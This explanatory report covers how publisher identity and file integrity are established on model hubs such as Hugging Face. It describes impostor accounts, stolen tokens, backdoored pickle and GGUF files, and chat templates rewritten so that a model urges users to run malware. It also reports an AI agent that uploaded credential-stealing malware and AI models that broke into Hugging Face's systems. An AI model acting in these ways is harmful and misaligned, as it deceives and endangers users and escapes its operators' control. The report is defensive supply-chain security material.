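# Provenance on public model hubs and in internal model registries: how publisher identity and version integrity are established

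## Model hubs, internal registries and what provenance has to establish

A model hub is a public website where people upload, describe and download trained AI models. Companies often copy these models into an internal model registry before using them. The registry is the company's own catalogue of models it may deploy, with names, version numbers and notes on each. Provenance is the record of who published a model, what they made it from and what anyone has done to it since. This record is often incomplete and sometimes false, because almost anyone can open an account on a hub and a model may pass through several hands before a company uses it.

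Hugging Face is by far the largest hub. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026 while scanning for malware. A repository is one folder of files on the hub. A popular release soon has many copies that other accounts have compressed, converted or trained further, so the number of distinct models is smaller. Google's Kaggle and Alibaba's ModelScope are smaller hubs.

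The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the hub, and promised that it would stay open to models from every builder. The deal has not closed. Fortune (2026), citing a securities filing, reported that it is expected to close in the first half of 2027. In October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The deal still needed regulatory clearance on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

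Ownership matters because a hub's operator stores the files, decides which files a given name leads to, and displays the publisher's name beside them. A user who checks nothing independently trusts the operator for all three. Nvidia is also, by Huang's account, the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models released there, so after the deal closes one company would be both the operator and a major publisher. Checks that don't require trusting the operator are worth having whoever runs the hub, and Nvidia's dual role is not evidence that it would tamper with anything.

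### What a model repository contains

A downloaded model is a folder of several kinds of file, most of which affect how the model behaves.

- The weights are the numbers that training has set, often billions of them. They make up nearly all of the folder's size, and publishers often split them over several files.
- The configuration describes the network's shape, for example how many layers it has. Without it the loading software would not know where the weights go.
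- The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces that the network can process, and turns the network's output back into text.
- The chat template is a small program that assembles the user's messages, and any standing instructions, into the exact text the model reads before each reply.
- Some repositories also contain program code, usually for a network design that the standard libraries do not support. The user's machine may run that code when it loads the model.

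These normally come with a model card, a page on which publishers describe the model, its uses and its limits. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that nothing prevents a publisher from lying on the card, so readers have to trust the publisher's description.

How these parts are stored on disk depends on the file format. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, puts almost everything in one file. According to Düzgün, the file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, a table of the tensors (the blocks of weights), some padding, and the weights themselves. Loading programs read only the byte ranges the header points to and ignore the rest. Safetensors, another common format, stores the weights in their own files, and the chat template is usually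 in a separate small text file.

Someone who checks only the weight files of a Safetensors model will miss a changed chat template, which can add instructions that the user never sees. Two GGUF files can hold identical weights and behave identically even though one has a Windows program attached after the last tensor. Integrity means that the files received are exactly the files the publisher released, so an integrity check has to cover every byte of every file in the folder.

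### From the trainer to the deployed system

A typical model starts on the trainer's machines, where the training run saves intermediate versions. The trainer picks one, converts it into a release format and uploads it through an account on the hub. That account supplies the namespace, the first part of a name such as Author/ModelName. The hub stores the files and publishes them under the full name.

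An engineer elsewhere, or an automated script, then requests the model from the hub by name and receives the files. Few organisations use the model exactly as downloaded. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that adapting a large model costs far less than training one, which is much of the reason hubs exist. The engineer may train the model a little further on company data, or compress it to fit cheaper hardware, and then enter the result in the internal registry under a new name, such as support-assistant, version 7. The deployment system copies the model from the registry and may never contact the hub.

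By this point, both the name and the bytes differ from what the publisher released, for legitimate reasons, so comparing the deployed files with the public ones will fail. Only the records people kept along the way, if any, connect support-assistant to its origin.

### Three separate questions

It helps to split provenance into three questions:

1. Who published this?
2. Are these the published bytes?
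3. How was the model made?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. In the larger of the two malware campaigns that Düzgün found, known as Mir2k, the operator uploaded two GGUF models with a remote-control program for Windows hidden inside, and later rewrote their chat templates so that the model would ask users to run it. A user who downloaded one of these files and compared it with the copy on the hub would have found an exact match. But the user would have known the publisher only by an account name, and would have had no reliable information about how the model was trained.

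Even if investigators identified the operator, someone who got a file of the same name from a colleague would still not know whether it was the same file. An anonymous publisher could also release a complete, truthful training record for another model, which would show how that model was made but not who published it or whether a particular copy is intact.

Full answers to all three would still not make a model safe. Mir2k's uploads would have been just as malicious if the operator's identity had been verified. Many other publishers openly label their models as dangerous. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. If those tags are accurate, users can learn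 from them how the model was modified and that it will probably comply with such requests.

Provenance lets users apply the trust they already have in a publisher to a particular set of files, and find the affected copies when that trust turns out to be misplaced.

### Digests, signatures and commits

Three pieces of standard machinery do most of the work in the systems that follow.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256 always produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Finding a second file that matches a given digest by trial and error would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is infeasible. Two people can therefore check that their copies of a 100-gigabyte file are identical by comparing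 the 64-character digests.

A reference digest guards well against transfer errors, but its protection against an attacker is limited by the security of the channel it came through. If the digest sits on the same page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too.

Public-key signatures solve part of this problem. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. The publisher then uses the private key to sign a file's digest, or a list of digests for a whole folder. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches those bytes, and nobody should be able to produce a matching signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed these bytes. It does not show whose key it is, and a thief who copies the key can produce equally valid signatures.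 Linking keys to people is the hard part, and signing systems do it in different ways.

Hugging Face builds its model repositories on Git, the version-control system that programmers use to track changes. Each saved state of a repository is a commit, which Git identifies by a hash computed from a listing of all the files' hashes, the previous commit's hash, the author's name, the date and a short message. Because each commit's hash depends on the previous one, altering an old version would change the identifier of every later version. For very large files, the repository holds a small pointer containing the file's digest, and the file itself is stored separately.

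A commit identifier thus fixes content and history, but it does not establish authorship, because Git accepts any author name the committer enters. An ordinary download request usually gives a name rather than a commit identifier, and the hub returns the newest commit on the main branch, which the publisher can change at any time. Requesting one exact commit or digest instead is called pinning. Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets, meant for things like intermediate training files. People can overwrite files in a bucket, and it keeps no version history, so those files have no commit to pin.

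### Points of attack along the path

Software engineers have worked on the same problem for longer. One of their frameworks, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), includes a diagram that uses letters to mark the places where someone could tamper with a program between its source code and its user. Meiklejohn and colleagues apply this diagram to models. Training code takes the place of source code, training data counts as one of the dependencies, the training run corresponds to the build that turns source code into a program, and the trained model is the finished product. Their examples cover points D to H, since A to C concern tampering with the source code itself.

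The table lists places in the order a model passes through them rather than alphabetically. It adds the download and the internal copy, to which their mapping does not assign separate letters.

| Place | What an attacker does there | SLSA letter | What the user gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Interferes with the run, or corrupts the data, base model or software it depends on | D, E | How the model was made |
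| Upload | Publishes a bad version through a stolen account or as an insider | F | Who published it |
| Hub storage | Replaces files on the hub's own systems | G | Whether the bytes are the published ones |
| Name lookup | Leads the user to the wrong model through a misleading name | H | Who published it |
| Download | Delivers altered files to one user, or through a copy of the hub | none | Whether the bytes are the published ones |
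| Internal copy | Swaps or relabels files inside the organisation | none | Possibly all three |

Meiklejohn and colleagues cite only one documented real case of interference with a training run, involving an intern whom ByteDance dismissed in 2024; the other examples are laboratory demonstrations. There have been more real attacks on the software that training depends on. Several have succeeded against PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known machine-learning frameworks, some through packages that the frameworks rely on and some through the automated systems that build and test them.

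The account is the weak point at the upload stage. By 2023, researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. Some maintainers can change hundreds of models, so a single stolen token may let an attacker do the same.

Attacks on the hub's storage looked more hypothetical when Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote, though they thought a malicious insider could easily carry one out. In July 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI models had broken into Hugging Face's data processing systems. That is different from altering published models, but it makes it harder to assume that attackers can't reach the hub's own machines.

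Meiklejohn and colleagues think misleading names require the least effort from an attacker, who doesn't need to break into anything and only has to persuade people to download the wrong model, for example by imitating a well-known company's account. They propose that publishers sign their models and record the signing in a public log, which they claim protects against bad uploads and compromised storage. Signing doesn't by itself stop impersonation, because an impostor can also sign models. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that supply-chain attacks are not the most urgent problem with open models and that the tools are still too unsettled for a fix to last. They reply that signing takes little effort and that hubs can adopt it without waiting for the frameworks to settle.

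A tampered download is the hardest case to detect, because a dishonest or compromised hub could send one customer a different file from the one everyone else receives. If the customer fetches the reference digest from the same hub, it will match the tampered file. To detect the change, the customer needs a digest from a source the hub does not control, or a public record that all users can see.

Work on public hubs pays little attention to internal copying, perhaps because it happens out of sight. Copying can go wrong even without an attacker. An engineer who converts a model to another format produces new bytes with a new digest, and unless the engineer notes the original commit, nobody can later compare the two by digest. Conversion can also be attacked directly. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention attacks on services that people used to convert models into safer formats.

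## How an account comes to stand for a publisher

Most users infer a model's publisher from the account that uploaded it. Someone who opens openai/privacy-filter sees OpenAI's name, a logo and perhaps a badge, and concludes that the files come from OpenAI. That is correct only if the account belongs to OpenAI and OpenAI authorised whoever uploaded the files. Attackers exploit this assumption by opening accounts that resemble a company's or by breaking into the real one.

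### Opening an account and an organisation

Anyone who registers a user account on Hugging Face gets a namespace and can publish models in it. Companies and research groups usually publish through an organisation, which is an account shared by several members. According to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*, the founder fills in a form to create one, then adds members individually, by sending them a link or by emailing them in bulk. The founder can also let people ask to join from the organisation's public page.

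None of these steps checks the name. In *Organization Verification*, a Hugging Face forum thread where abdusahmbzuai asked how verification works, another user complained that strangers had registered their company's name and were using its logos. A Hugging Face employee, who took the company to be Jina AI, replied that anyone can create an organisation under any name, and pointed out that the jina-ai account had no verified mark. The employee suggested that the company could open another organisation under a similar name, such as jinaai, and ask for verification. The employee also suggested that Hugging Face could ask the holder to hand over the name, or that the company could complain to the legal department. If the company took the similar name, the squatter would keep the more obvious one, and anyone who guessed the address would reach the squatter's page.

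A name therefore goes to whoever registers it first. Security researchers at Unit 42 found that anyone can re-register the name of a deleted account, so a name can also pass to a new owner.

### What the verified mark checks

The verified mark is a badge on an organisation's page. To get one, an administrator enters the organisation's web domain in the settings, and the request stays pending until Hugging Face processes it. The employee who answered abdusahmbzuai said staff do this by hand. According to a later reply in the same thread, the criterion is that members have email addresses at that domain.

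According to Hugging Face's current *Advanced Security* documentation, the badge comes with a setting for organisations with a verified domain. The setting requires an administrator to approve each new user whose email address matches the domain. The page covers Team and Enterprise plan features, which suggests that publishers without one of these plans can't get the badge this way.

The approval setting matters because the domain also determines who can join. Hugging Face explained in an older version of its documentation that once an organisation has set its domain, any user with a matching email address can join. An attacker who took over one employee's mailbox could probably have joined too, unless a person had to approve each request.

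A badge on the page of an organisation called Acme means that Hugging Face has linked the organisation to a web domain, such as acme.com. The reader still has to know that acme.com belongs to the Acme they have in mind, since two honest companies can have similar names and separate domains. The badge doesn't identify the member who uploaded a particular model or show that the company approved the upload. It also isn't evidence of what is in the files, because Hugging Face gives it to organisations, not individual models.

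A missing badge proves even less about a publisher. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted 199 verified organisations out of 6,243, or about 3%, though that share may have changed a good deal since. Even important publishers could be unverified. In an undated request titled *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen" (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, myazid asked Hugging Face for a badge for the organisation that publishes the official releases of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models and one of the most widely used in the world. Hugging Face also turns some applicants down. In the forum thread *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, a user who had been refused found that clearing the domain field and entering the same domain again sent a new request.

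Automated downloads bypass the badge. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, an undated post by the security company's researchers, notes that people easily overlook a missing badge on the website, and that a program fetching a model gets no indication of whether the organisation is verified. Protect AI has an interest in the point because it sells a product that screens for verified organisations. The problem is still serious for companies whose scripts fetch models by name, because whoever wrote the script may have chosen the model without looking at the publisher's page.

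Some other services also rely on Hugging Face accounts. Evaluation Cards, a site that collects test results for AI models, puts a checkmark on results that a developer submits through an account associated with its Hugging Face organisation. *Get a verified checkmark*, a page on the site, describes this as a signal that the numbers come "straight from the source". If an impostor's organisation passed Hugging Face's verification, the results it submitted to Evaluation Cards would carry a second checkmark based on the same mistake.

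### How impostors borrow a name

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) gives the official repository as openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then among the hub's top trending repositories.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the impostor copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF about the model. The main change was an added instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS. The loader first ran decoy code with fake training output. It then called `_verify_checksum_integrity`, a function that verified nothing and instead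 turned off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command led to further downloads and eventually to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

Because the command was stored on the other site, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository. A user who had confirmed by comparing digests that they had the published files would still have run whatever command the attacker had posted at the time.

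The attacker probably relied on people thinking that an account called Open-OSS was a natural home for OpenAI's open-source releases. The name was not a misspelling of openai, since turning one into the other takes four single-character edits even ignoring capitals, which is a lot for a six-letter name. The second half of the full name, privacy-filter, matched OpenAI's exactly. Only the namespace is exclusive to one account, so anyone can call a model privacy-filter in their own namespace. Honest users who compress or convert a model routinely reuse its name.

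Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, presented as small test versions of Qwen2. The attackers did not imitate the publisher's account. The most popular repository in the campaign, which Pluto reported in October 2026, was MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny. It contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's machine and disguised it as a Linux system process. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

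The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The script ran only if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`, which lets a repository's own code run when the model loads. Hugging Face's automatic scanners didn't detect it. The name MENXIANGYU doesn't suggest Alibaba, so a user who checked the namespace would have had reason to stop. But many users of tiny test models presumably don't care who made them, since they only want to see whether their server works.

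Some impostors register accounts under the names of well-known companies. Protect AI found repositories using the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe, and several of these fake accounts hosted models with malicious code. An account called facebook-llama imitated meta-llama, the account where Facebook's parent company publishes its Llama models. Another, alshaya, used the name of the retail company Alshaya Group. Its model file collected the user's environment variables, settings in which programs often keep passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker's server.

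Typosquatting, in the narrow sense, means registering a name that differs from another by only a character or two, so that people mistake it for the other. *TypoSmart* (2025) gives the example of qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased on Hugging Face, where q replaces both g's in google. The site's design may make such names harder to notice. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024), a security researcher who had used fake accounts in authorised test attacks and bug bounty work, complained that Hugging Face's font makes characters such as 1 and l hard to tell apart.

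Academic researchers tried to measure the problem in a study published in 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded, and the names of 219,812 datasets with those of the top 100 trending. They also examined 127,011 organisations.

| What they examined | Possible squats | What they found among these |
|---|---|---|
| 1,020,755 models | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
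| 219,812 datasets | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, judging from a sample |
| 127,011 organisations | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

That makes roughly 160 harmful models and about 15 malicious organisations, which is few for a hub of that size. But the method would miss many of the cases above. A model released two weeks ago may not yet be among the 100 most downloaded, and a comparison of spellings won't necessarily connect Open-OSS with OpenAI. The counts are better evidence about look-alike spellings than about impersonation in general.

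Removing impostors has limited effect when new accounts are easy to create. Hugging Face and ModelScope both removed accounts connected with the fake Qwen2 models after complaints, but Antipov reports that another 19 repositories appeared within days. By the time of the report, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy was still available under another account. In November, the security company JFrog found an impostor that returned even faster. The publisher used a new account to upload a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys, then came back under a different name five hours later, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). This publisher was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, it ran its own malware and leaked its own keys. Hugging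 Face disabled all 13 of its repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Kaggle, ModelScope and Ollama each have their own account systems, so a badge on Hugging Face does not verify an account with the same name elsewhere, and a ban on one hub does not automatically apply on the others. Ollama is a popular tool for running models on personal computers and has its own public library of models. Cornelißen (2026) checked that library on 29 November for *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from the two malware campaigns that Düzgün described. A model from the account timdedid, which was behind the smaller campaign, was still available on Ollama and had 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 digest matched that of a malicious file from Hugging Face. Hubs could therefore have found this copy by exchanging lists of digests,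 although an attacker can avoid a match by changing a single byte of the file.

### Employees who joined the wrong organisation

An impostor can also get a company's employees to upload its models to a fake organisation. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists such a case as AML.CS0027 in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to Prompt Risk DB's copy of the record, a security researcher registered an unverified organisation in a company's name. Employees found it, mistook it for the official one, joined it and uploaded private models. As the organisation's owner, the researcher could read and change all of these models.

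The researcher then gave one of the models a layer that could run any code, and used it to start Sliver, an open-source tool for controlling other people's computers. The researcher put the altered model back in the same repository. It still worked normally, but loading it also started Sliver, disguised under the name training.bin. From there the researcher searched environment variables and notebooks for access keys. Some of the later steps in the record, such as stealing the keys, are ones the researcher could have taken but did not.

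Unusually, the impostor in this attack deceives the publishers. The employees had made the model and uploaded it there, and they would have confirmed this to a colleague who asked, but the researcher changed the files after the upload.

5stars217 describes using the same technique and calls it the most effective way of getting a malicious model in front of people. The founder of a fake organisation can invite anyone at the company it imitates, and Hugging Face sends the invitation, so it looks much more official than a message from a stranger's Gmail address. Often no invitation is needed, because employees search for their company and ask to join, and 5stars217 then gives them write access.

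To make this attack harder, 5stars217 proposed that invitations should appear to come from the person who sends them, and that founders of an organisation might have to show that they have an email address at the matching domain. Hugging Face could also watch for several accounts operating from the same browser session, since attackers tend to get careless about keeping their fake identities separate. The approval settings that Hugging Face now offers do little against this attack because they control who joins the real organisation, and here the employees joined a different one. A company can protect itself better by opening an organisation under its own name before someone else does and telling its staff the exact address.

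### Downloads, likes and trending rank

People who can't judge a publisher often go by popularity, which can mislead them. HiddenLayer reports that the fake Privacy Filter repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The company considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

The evidence is clearest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. It is very hard to see how genuine interest would produce 657 such names out of 667, even though plenty of real people have usernames like these. Some of the accounts also followed anthfu, a user who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malicious loader on 24 April.

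HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so outsiders can't tell how many were real. HiddenLayer already warned in the first version of its report, when the count was over 200,000, that the number was "likely artificially inflated". TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless described the downloads as "more than 240,000 computers" to which the attackers had distributed malware. A download is a request for files, so one computer can account for thousands of downloads, and downloading the repository doesn't infect a computer unless someone runs the loader.

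The fake qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, most of the roughly 32,000 for the whole campaign. Antipov reports the researchers' warning that download counts are not counts of infected servers. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Some of the downloads therefore did damage, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the download count.

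None of these numbers is evidence of identity. Even genuine downloads show only that people wanted the model, and some may have wanted it because they were wrong about who published it. Popularity over several years is somewhat better, since a fake account of a famous company would probably have attracted complaints by then. But this doesn't help with a model released last month, and people are most likely to look for a model soon after its release.

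A link from the publisher's own website to the account is better evidence. Anyone can link to a genuine OpenAI document from a model card, as the impostor did, but faking a link from OpenAI's website to a Hugging Face account is much harder because the attacker would need to get into the website.

### Access tokens and service accounts

An attacker who gets into the real account needs no disguise. The malicious model appears under the right name and below the right badge.

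An attacker often doesn't need a password. Programs that upload models usually identify themselves with an access token, a long string of characters that replaces a password. A developer creates the token on the hub and stores it where the program can read it. Anyone who copies the token can do everything it permits, and developers can easily leave tokens in code that later becomes public. Researchers had found 1,681 exposed Hugging Face tokens by 2023, and the owners have presumably revoked most of them. The weakness remains wherever people still store tokens of this kind, because a personal access token works until someone revokes it.

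Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof at login, such as a code from a phone. Hugging Face lets organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans require it of all members. This helps against a thief who has only a password, but less against one who has a token, because unattended programs must be able to work without anyone typing in a code. 5stars217 expected in 2024 that criminals would move from fake accounts to taking over popular real ones, as had happened at npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. npm responded by making two-factor authentication compulsory for its most used packages, and 5stars217 wanted Hugging Face to do the same.

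Another drawback of personal tokens is that they belong to a person. If the engineer who set up a company's uploads leaves and loses access, the uploads stop. If the company forgets to remove that access, the former employee can still publish in its name. On 12 June 2026 Hugging Face introduced service accounts for organisations on its Enterprise plan (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). A service account belongs to the organisation, and programs use it instead of a person's account. Administrators give it tokens that cover only what each program needs, and can replace or revoke them at any time. Uploads then no longer depend on one employee's account, but someone still has to store the token, and a thief can still copy it.

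### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. It suits publishers who upload through an automated build job, a series of commands that a service such as GitHub Actions runs, for example, when the code changes. The job proves its identity to the hub, which gives it a temporary token. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, adopted the method in April 2023 (PyPI, 2023). Hugging Face followed on 8 June 2026 (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

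The publisher first has to tell the hub which job to trust. In an example from Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, a company called acme publishes the model acme/awesome-model and keeps its code in the GitHub repository acme/awesome-model-training. Someone with permission to write to the model opens its settings, chooses GitHub Actions as the provider and enters three conditions: the repository must be acme/awesome-model-training, the branch must be main, and the workflow file, which lists the job's commands, must be publish.yml.

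After that, each upload goes as follows.

1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub issues a short signed statement that describes the job, including its repository, branch and workflow. These details are called claims. The token also has to name Hugging Face as its intended recipient, so one made for another site won't work.
2. The job sends this token to Hugging Face, together with the name of the model it wants to write to. It sends no password.
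3. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature, the intended recipient and the claims. Every condition in the settings must match exactly. If the branch is main-2 instead of main, Hugging Face refuses.
4. If everything matches, Hugging Face returns its own access token. This token lasts 60 minutes from the exchange and can write to acme/awesome-model but to nothing else in acme's namespace. The job can't extend it, so a longer job has to repeat the exchange.
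5. The job uploads the files. Hugging Face attributes the upload to a system user labelled [OIDC], with a reference to the service and job behind it. OIDC stands for OpenID Connect, the standard that defines the identity tokens.

The method works with GitLab, CircleCI and any other provider that follows the standard, including one the publisher runs. A version for downloading gives a job a read-only token for models that require permission to access.

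| | Personal access token | Service account token | Trusted publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it stands for | One person | The organisation | One build job |
| How long it works | Until someone revokes it | Until an administrator replaces or revokes it | 60 minutes |
| What the publisher must keep secret | The token | The token | Nothing between uploads |
| What a thief could change | Whatever the token permits, possibly many models | Whatever the administrator allowed | One model |

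If a thief finds a personal token in a log file from last year, it may still give access to hundreds of models, whereas a token from trusted publishing expires an hour after the job requests it.

### Why control of the build job is enough

With trusted publishing, the hub checks that the right job is running instead of checking who is uploading, so anyone who can change what that job does can publish. Suppose an attacker steals the GitHub password of an acme engineer who may edit the main branch. The attacker changes publish.yml so that it uploads different weights. When the job runs, GitHub correctly reports its repository, branch and workflow, all three match, and Hugging Face issues a token. The attacker never needed an account with access to acme on Hugging Face, so acme's two-factor authentication rules there made no difference.

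PyPI warns publishers that weaknesses in such workflows "can be equivalent to credential compromise". On Hugging Face, each token works for only one repository, so an attacker who exploits such a weakness can compromise only one model at a time. If acme publishes ten models from the same GitHub repository, the attacker can repeat the attack for each one.

The conditions in the settings determine how many people can do this. Hugging Face requires only the repository condition and recommends the other two. Without those two, any job on any branch of acme/awesome-model-training would qualify, and an engineer who isn't allowed to change the main branch could publish by adding a workflow to their own branch. The software that the job runs is also a risk, because build jobs often use components that other people wrote, and a malicious component could change the files before the upload or request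 a token for itself.

Someone with brief access to the real account could also add their own build job as a trusted publisher, since permission to write to a model is enough to manage its trusted publishers. They could then still publish after the owner had changed the password and revoked every token. Hugging Face logs each addition and removal, but the owner has to check the log to discover the change.

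Other registries have added protections that Hugging Face's example lacks. GitHub names, like those on model hubs, can change hands, so a condition that mentions only acme/awesome-model-training could in principle match a stranger who later took over the name. PyPI therefore also checks the permanent number that GitHub assigns to a repository's owner, as its *Internals and Technical Details* explains. GitHub recommends rules that limit which branches and tags may use a publishing environment, a protected set of job settings. npm separates preparing a release from publishing it. By default, trusted publishers set up on npm since 3 September 2026 can only prepare releases, and the package's owner has to explicitly allow direct publishing. A hijacked job with the default permission could therefore prepare a bad release but not publish it directly.

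Even a job that nobody has tampered with proves little about the weights it uploads. PyPI notes that trusted publishing does not address whether anyone modified a package before or after the build. It probably leaves more unchecked for models than for ordinary software. A job can often build a program from source in minutes, but training a large model takes many processors and a long time, so it usually happens elsewhere and the job only fetches the result. If someone has replaced the finished weights in storage, the job will upload the replacement to acme/awesome-model, and the record will still correctly identify the job that uploaded it.

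## What hubs check in uploaded files

A record of which account or build job uploaded a model doesn't show what is in the files, and hubs often have little information about the uploader. Hugging Face can't vet millions of people, so it automatically scans every upload for dangerous content, whether it comes from OpenAI or a new account.

The main danger is that some model files can run a program on the computer that opens them.

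### Why loading a model can run code

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-based formats from code-based ones. A data-based file describes numbers and settings, and the loading program's own code determines how to use them. A code-based file contains step-by-step instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loading program executes.

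The most important code-based format is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and PyTorch's default for weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can name a function from a Python module and make the loader call it. Pickle needs this ability to rebuild unusual objects, such as a network layer a researcher has invented, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs commands. The rest of the file may still load normally, so the user gets a working model and notices nothing.

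Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these repositories included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, so a hub that banned the format would have to turn away some of its best-known contributors.

PyTorch has made pickle less dangerous by adding a restricted loader that accepts little besides tensors and simple values. This loader has been the default since version 2.6, according to ThreatRoundup. Users must then get the code that defines the network separately, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that the same risk returns if that code is untrusted.

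A Safetensors file contains tensors and a description of them, but no instructions for the loader to call a function. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file if the declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end, as they can with a GGUF file. But Safetensors only covers the weights, and a repository can contain other files that matter.

Uploaded files can include Python code that publishers supply for unusual network designs. If the user enables `trust_remote_code`, this code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five hubs, so refusing to run any of it would rule out many models.

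The chat template also remains a risk. Programs such as llama.cpp run it in a restricted engine, where it normally can't access the operating system, but it can still add hidden instructions to the prompt.

Some data-based formats are also less safe than they look. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras, a machine-learning framework, and Skops, a tool for saving models from the scikit-learn library. Both describe models in JSON, a plain text format, but their loaders turn that text into Python objects, and a carefully written description could make the loader run an attacker's code. The developers have fixed all six. In a private exchange about one of the vulnerabilities, Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

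### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs several scanners, some of its own and some from security companies.

- ClamAV, a free antivirus program, checks every file for malware. It originally missed harmful pickle files, but Cisco, whose researchers maintain it, has since added detection of unsafe code in common model formats.
- The pickle scanner lists the functions and modules that a pickle file refers to, without running the file. Hugging Face shows the list beside the file and highlights suspicious entries.
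- TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders have left in their files. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that uploaders get an email when a key turns out to work.
- Protect AI has scanned models since October 2024 with its Guardian scanner. JFrog's scanner tries to work out whether any code it finds is actually malicious, in order to reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.
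- VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that its findings would appear beside files on Hugging Face.

The malware scan starts at each commit and can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A badge then marks the file as ok or infected. If a file has neither mark, its scan may be queued, running or failed, and the user can't tell which. When a scanner marks even one file as unsafe, visitors to the repository see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. The documentation doesn't mention blocking the download. Scripts that request a model by name bypass both this warning and the verified mark.

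The secrets scan mostly protects publishers, and only if they act on the email. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on the hub. The study covered datasets, so it doesn't show how many credentials are in model repositories.

### Other hubs

Digregorio and colleagues compared the documentation of five hubs in 2025. Hugging Face was the only one that described any scanning of uploads.

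| Hub | What its users rely on instead of documented scans |
|---|---|
| Kaggle | Isolated online notebooks and standard file formats |
| TensorFlow Hub, now part of Kaggle | The SavedModel format, which its developers call unsafe for untrusted models |
| Keras Hub | The .keras format and the checks in the Keras loader |
| PyTorch Hub | Their own judgement |

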